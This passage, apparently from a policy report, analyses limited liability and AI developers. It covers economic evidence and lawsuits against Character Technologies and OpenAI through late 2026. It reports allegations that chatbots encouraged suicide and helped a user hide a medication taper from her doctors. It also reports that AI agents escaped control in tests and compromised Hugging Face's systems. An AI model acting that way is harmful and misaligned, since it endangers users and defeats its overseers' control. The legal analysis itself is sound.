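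Weinstein also studied what happened when American Express adopted limited liability. Simkovic (2018) reports in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* that neither this study nor the Californian one found much evidence that shareholders benefited. Simkovic adds that American Express financed itself mainly with short-term debt and that the results may not apply to companies facing large tort claims.

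California and American Express show that large companies can raise money without limited liability, but an AI developer might have to pay more to raise it, because its investors could face damages greater than the value of the whole company. An investor who accepted a small chance of owing a few thousand dollars to a Californian bank might refuse an unknown chance of owing millions to strangers.

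### The claim that limited liability costs 20 per cent of GDP

LoPucki argues that limited liability does enormous economic damage, and cites Simkovic's estimate of $4.3 trillion in 2017, or about 20 per cent of American GDP. Simkovic was estimating something much broader, though the abstract of LoPucki's article describes the figure as the loss from the risks that limited liability shifts onto others.

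The figure comes from Ralph Estes, an accountant who tried to add up all the costs that American businesses imposed on other people. He arrived at $2.618 trillion in 1994. Simkovic adjusted this for inflation to $4.311 trillion in 2017 and divided it by that year's GDP of $19.391 trillion to get 22 per cent. Estes counted not only companies but also partnerships and other businesses without limited liability.

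| Part of Estes's total | Amount in 1994 | Likely role of limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing, monopolies and deceptive advertising | $1.2 trillion | Small, since a rich company can profit from all three |
| Deaths from cancer caused by work | $274.7 billion | Possibly large, since an employer may have closed before workers fall ill |
| Health costs of air pollution | $225.9 billion | Uncertain, since victims can rarely trace their illness to one company |
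| Everything else, including accidents and unsafe products | About $917 billion | Varies with the company's ability to pay |

Calculating the cost of limited liability would require knowing how much of this harm would disappear if owners had to pay their companies' debts. Estes did not try to measure that. A profitable factory that legally pollutes a town owes nothing for the harm, so its owners would owe nothing even without limited liability.

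Simkovic acknowledges problems with the method and also gives a lower estimate of about $897 billion, or 4 to 5 per cent of GDP. It covers only cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace injuries and workplace cancer. The two estimates are not independent, because both use the same $274.7 billion figure for workplace cancer. That figure makes up nearly half of the lower estimate before adjusting for inflation. The lower estimate does not isolate the effect of limited liability either.

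Akey and Appel's results suggest that effect could be much smaller. If limited liability increased all the harms on Estes's list, apart from price-fixing and the other market abuses, by 9 per cent, it would have cost about $190 billion in 2017, or 1 per cent of GDP. This is only an illustration, because *Bestfoods* changed just part of what parent companies could owe, and other harms may respond differently. But 1 per cent of GDP would still be a serious cost, and it is a more plausible figure than 20 per cent.

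Simkovic argues more convincingly that limited liability can do harm even though large companies seldom go bankrupt over accidents. Victims owed $1 billion by a company that has only $600 million may settle for $500 million to avoid years in court. The case never appears in bankruptcy statistics, but the victims lose half of what they were owed. Some people may not sue at all if they expect to collect nothing.

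### How much of this applies to AI developers

The pollution study is most relevant to an AI group that puts a risky model in a separate subsidiary. If the parent does not have to pay the subsidiary's debts, it has less reason to fund safety work, just as the chemical companies had less reason to replace old equipment. The link between pollution and executives' pay is also relevant, because AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. The Texan results apply more to small developers, which could go bankrupt over an accident that would barely affect Alphabet's finances.

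Catastrophes, though, are too rare to study in the same way. Cleaning up a seriously polluted American site costs $43 million on average, and the country has had more than a thousand such sites. Bank failures were common enough for researchers to compare states. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that making their owners liable would reduce it to 0.9 per cent. Over 20 years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1 without the rule and 0.9 with it. No study could detect that difference, even if it were worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

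Owners and managers would have the same difficulty. A bank shareholder in 1925 could see other banks fail and their shareholders receive bills. An AI investor who has never seen a catastrophe may treat a small chance of one as zero, in which case personal liability would not make them more careful. Personal liability might also frighten investors away even from developers whose models are fairly safe.

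The size of the harm matters too. Double liability could double what a bank's shareholders had at stake, which might cover much of the depositors' loss. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than a developer and its owners have between them, so a similar rule might make much less difference to how careful they are.

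## What lawsuits against AI developers show so far

By early December 2026, no ruling in the leading lawsuits over harm from AI had depended on limited liability or whether the developer could afford to pay. The parties have argued about whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is free speech, what the developer should have done to protect people, and whether the chatbot caused the harm. Courts have answered few of these questions because the best-known case settled and most of the others have barely begun.

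### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In 2023 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. He grew attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

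The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she threw out only one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the company's main defence was free speech. The First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech as well as to speak, and Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right. But the company first had to show that a language model's output is speech. Conway criticised it for comparing its chatbots to video game characters without explaining what they had in common. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, so the company could raise the argument again later.

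The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds for decades. In 1989, for example, one rejected a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had led to her son's suicide. The comparison is weaker for an app that writes new text for one teenager, and it does not help a company that failed to check its users' ages.

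Conway made much the same distinction on product liability, letting Garcia's claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as the missing age checks, rather than ideas its characters expressed. A year earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had reported that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product. Conway also held that the company could owe Setzer a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

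The judge had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true. Garcia might have found it harder to prove causation to a jury, since Setzer's therapist, who did not know about the app, had blamed social media. The case never reached a jury because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms.

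A defendant usually cannot appeal this kind of ruling immediately, and the case settled before any higher court reviewed it, so other judges are free to disagree. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants false hope or lead to so many suits that they destroy the AI industry. Investors do not seem to expect lawsuits to destroy the industry, given the valuation OpenAI was seeking while the suits against it multiplied.

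### Private suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his misuse of it had partly caused his death. It also cited its terms of use, which require children to have a parent's consent and users to agree not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

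OpenAI also claimed immunity under section 230 of a 1996 act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. This protection fits a chatbot badly because the developer's own model writes the text. Character Technologies did not rely on section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, and none of the rulings described here depends on it.

Similar suits followed. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them, in which users or their families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own claim. The cases had to wait for a trial judge, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated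 in California state court* (2026) reported.

In April, a federal judge refused to pause another case against OpenAI, brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The estate is suing over his suicide. A separate state case concerns Adams's death, and the judge doubted that it would resolve everything (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). OpenAI's terms of use are a much weaker defence to the claim over Adams's death, because her son was the user.

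#### Proving that a chatbot caused an illness or death

Causation may be the hardest question in the medical cases. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, alleges that ChatGPT advised him to rest in a recliner and described his groin pain as probably minor. Hours later, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs. His lawyers say his doctors blamed the clots on his immobility (Tech Justice Law, *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2026). But he was already ill, and OpenAI could argue that he might have developed clots anyway, or that he should have seen a doctor.

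The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October over her death. They allege that ChatGPT helped her taper off her medication and hide this from her doctors. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Because this condition sometimes kills people who take their medication, her parents will have to show that she died because she stopped taking hers. They also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

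#### Crimes by users

Three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University concern what OpenAI owes to people harmed by its users. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

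A woman whose ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her is suing OpenAI for negligent entrustment, among other claims, in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). People more often bring this claim against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. The claimant must show that the lender knew, or should have known, that the particular borrower was dangerous. In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order might have prevented further harm, but it did not decide whether OpenAI owed the woman any money.

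#### A case that OpenAI won

OpenAI has won at least one case outright. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled against him in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes and the journalist had not believed the accusation. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss. A warning is a strong defence to defamation because a false statement does little damage if nobody believes it, but it would help less if someone followed dangerous medical advice despite the warning.

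### Suits by state governments

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, 2026). The state alleges that they misled people about ChatGPT's safety and unlawfully collected children's data. It wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, as well as damages for negligence and defective design.

The first dispute was about which court should hear the case. In September, a federal judge sent it back to a Florida state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for an injunction aimed at OpenAI's development of AI (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

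Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they too allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. Much of this dispute will probably be about what OpenAI told the public, which may be easier to prove than a claim that a conversation caused somebody's death.

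California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the public shares. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

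Causation should be unusually easy to prove in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the company has acknowledged that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems. The argument will be about OpenAI's precautions. The Los Angeles Times reported that California considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the state was targeting a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal, but it also makes it harder to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

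California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Penalties would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, but could reach $25 billion if it counted 5 million Californians whom OpenAI had misled. Penalties go to the government rather than to victims, although California also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly. The state's main aim is to make OpenAI change its business practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

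| Case | Main points in dispute | Individuals sued | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Free speech, product status, duty of care | Both founders | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Causation, terms of use, immunity | Altman | OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Fault, warnings, proof of loss | None | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
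| Florida State University shooting | Duty of care, product status, free speech | – | OpenAI asked for dismissal in October 2026 |
| Florida's suit | Misleading claims, negligence, product defects | Altman | Back in state court since September 2026 |
| Eight states' suits | Misleading claims about safety | – | Filed in October 2026 |
| California's suit | Precautions during tests, misleading claims | None | Filed in November 2026 |

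### Suing founders and chief executives

The Raines, Winters, Wan's parents, the stalking victim and Florida sued Altman personally. They do not need to pierce the corporate veil, because they accuse Altman of committing torts himself. Winters alleges that Altman sped up the launch of the GPT-4o model in 2024 and deliberately bypassed safety procedures. Florida makes a similar allegation and adds that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release.

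These claims depend on proving what Altman did. A 1986 California Supreme Court case, *Frances T. v. Village Green*, suggests what might be enough. After a burglary, a woman put up outdoor lights at her flat. The directors of the owners' association made her disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court held that she could sue the directors personally, because they had allegedly known of the danger and made it worse. The claim against Altman would look similar if he overruled staff who wanted more safety tests, but it would be much weaker if he only ran the company while others decided how to test the model.

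Courts have not yet decided whether Altman is liable. The only detailed ruling on AI founders, in *Garcia*, was about whether a Florida court had power over Shazeer and De Freitas, who lived elsewhere. Garcia conceded that the court had no such power under the ordinary rules. She argued that the founders had dominated Character Technologies so completely that the court's power over the company extended to them. This argument required her to meet the test for piercing the corporate veil, but only to get the founders into court.

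Conway refused to dismiss the founders and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence. She noted an allegation that they set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". In August 2025 the founders again asked the court to dismiss them and denied being the company's "alter egos" (MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025)). Two families in Texas made the same argument as Garcia, according to Mealey's *Character.AI Founders, Families, Debate Jurisdiction In Chatbot Suit* (2025).

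Altman lives in California, so people who sue him there avoid this problem, but Florida may not. Florida courts generally have no power over an executive for work done in another state for a company, unless the executive committed fraud or deliberately did wrong. That may be one reason Florida accuses Altman of wilful misconduct as well as carelessness.

#### The company can pay its executives' bills

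Even an executive who loses in court may not have to pay. Delaware law lets a company cover an executive's legal costs, settlements and damages if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. A chief executive who rushed out a model to beat a competitor might pass this test even if a jury found the decision reckless towards users. California also generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur doing their jobs, a rule that could apply to the unnamed OpenAI staff whom Winters is suing.

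Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can pay when the company cannot. But these policies usually exclude claims for physical injury, so they might not cover a death linked to a chatbot. The company's general liability insurance normally protects its executives against such claims, unless the insurer has excluded AI.

A personal claim against an executive adds most when the company cannot pay. Suppose a jury awards a family $50 million against a developer and its chief executive. The family can collect the money only once. If the developer is solvent and covers the executive's share, the executive loses nothing. If the developer is bankrupt, its promise to pay is worth little, and the family can pursue the executive's house and savings.

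#### Criminal charges

American criminal law can sometimes punish executives for offences they did not know about. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive is guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in one of its warehouses. He was fined only $250, but two executives of an egg company received three months in jail after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

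The doctrine applies only to certain offences, mainly under laws on food, medicines, medical devices and pollution. No similar federal statute covers general-purpose AI models, although a developer that sold an AI system as a medical device might fall under the existing medical device law. Florida's attorney general has also investigated possible criminal charges against OpenAI. Without such a statute, prosecutors would usually have to prove intent or extreme carelessness. A conviction might deter other executives, but it would not make shareholders pay the company's debts.

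### Suing parents and investors

Claimants have sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's investors for what they allegedly did, rather than for owning shares. Winters calls the foundation the body that governs OpenAI and sets its safety mission. Florida adds that the foundation publishes the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. Both are trying to show, as the federal government tried to in *Bestfoods*, that the parent took part in the harmful activity.

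Winters is also suing up to ten unnamed investors for allegedly pressing OpenAI to release GPT-4o before it had finished proper safety tests. He will have to identify them and prove that they applied this pressure. Adams's estate sued Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, alleging that it approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short.

*Garcia* shows how an investor can become a defendant. Google had supplied Character Technologies with computing power in exchange for a loan that could convert into shares, and argued that it was only an investor and a supplier. Conway let the claims against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that it had also contributed technology, tailored its services to the company and known from its own research that such chatbots could be dangerous. Garcia dropped Google's parent, Alphabet, from the case but lost little,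 since Google itself could easily pay.

### What settlements leave unknown

Delay has been a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs than shareholders' limited liability. Garcia waited about 15 months for a settlement, and the Raines have waited as long without a reported verdict. Contract terms can also matter more than a company's wealth. One of the Texas mothers told a Senate hearing in 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her into private arbitration under terms that limited its liability to $100.

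The sums at stake are still small for a leading developer. If juries awarded $100 million in each of the 12 coordinated cases, OpenAI would owe $1.2 billion, less than Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement. People continue to sue, and Tech Justice Law filed three new cases on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

The Character.AI settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the families received, or whether the company, its founders, Google or insurers paid. They also cannot tell whether any family accepted less because it doubted that Character Technologies could pay a large award. Most tort claims settle, so these details may often remain unknown even as the number of cases grows.

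Court records also leave out some victims of developers that can't pay damages. Injury lawyers in the United States usually earn a share of what they recover, so a family with a good claim against a bankrupt start-up might not find a lawyer willing to take the case.
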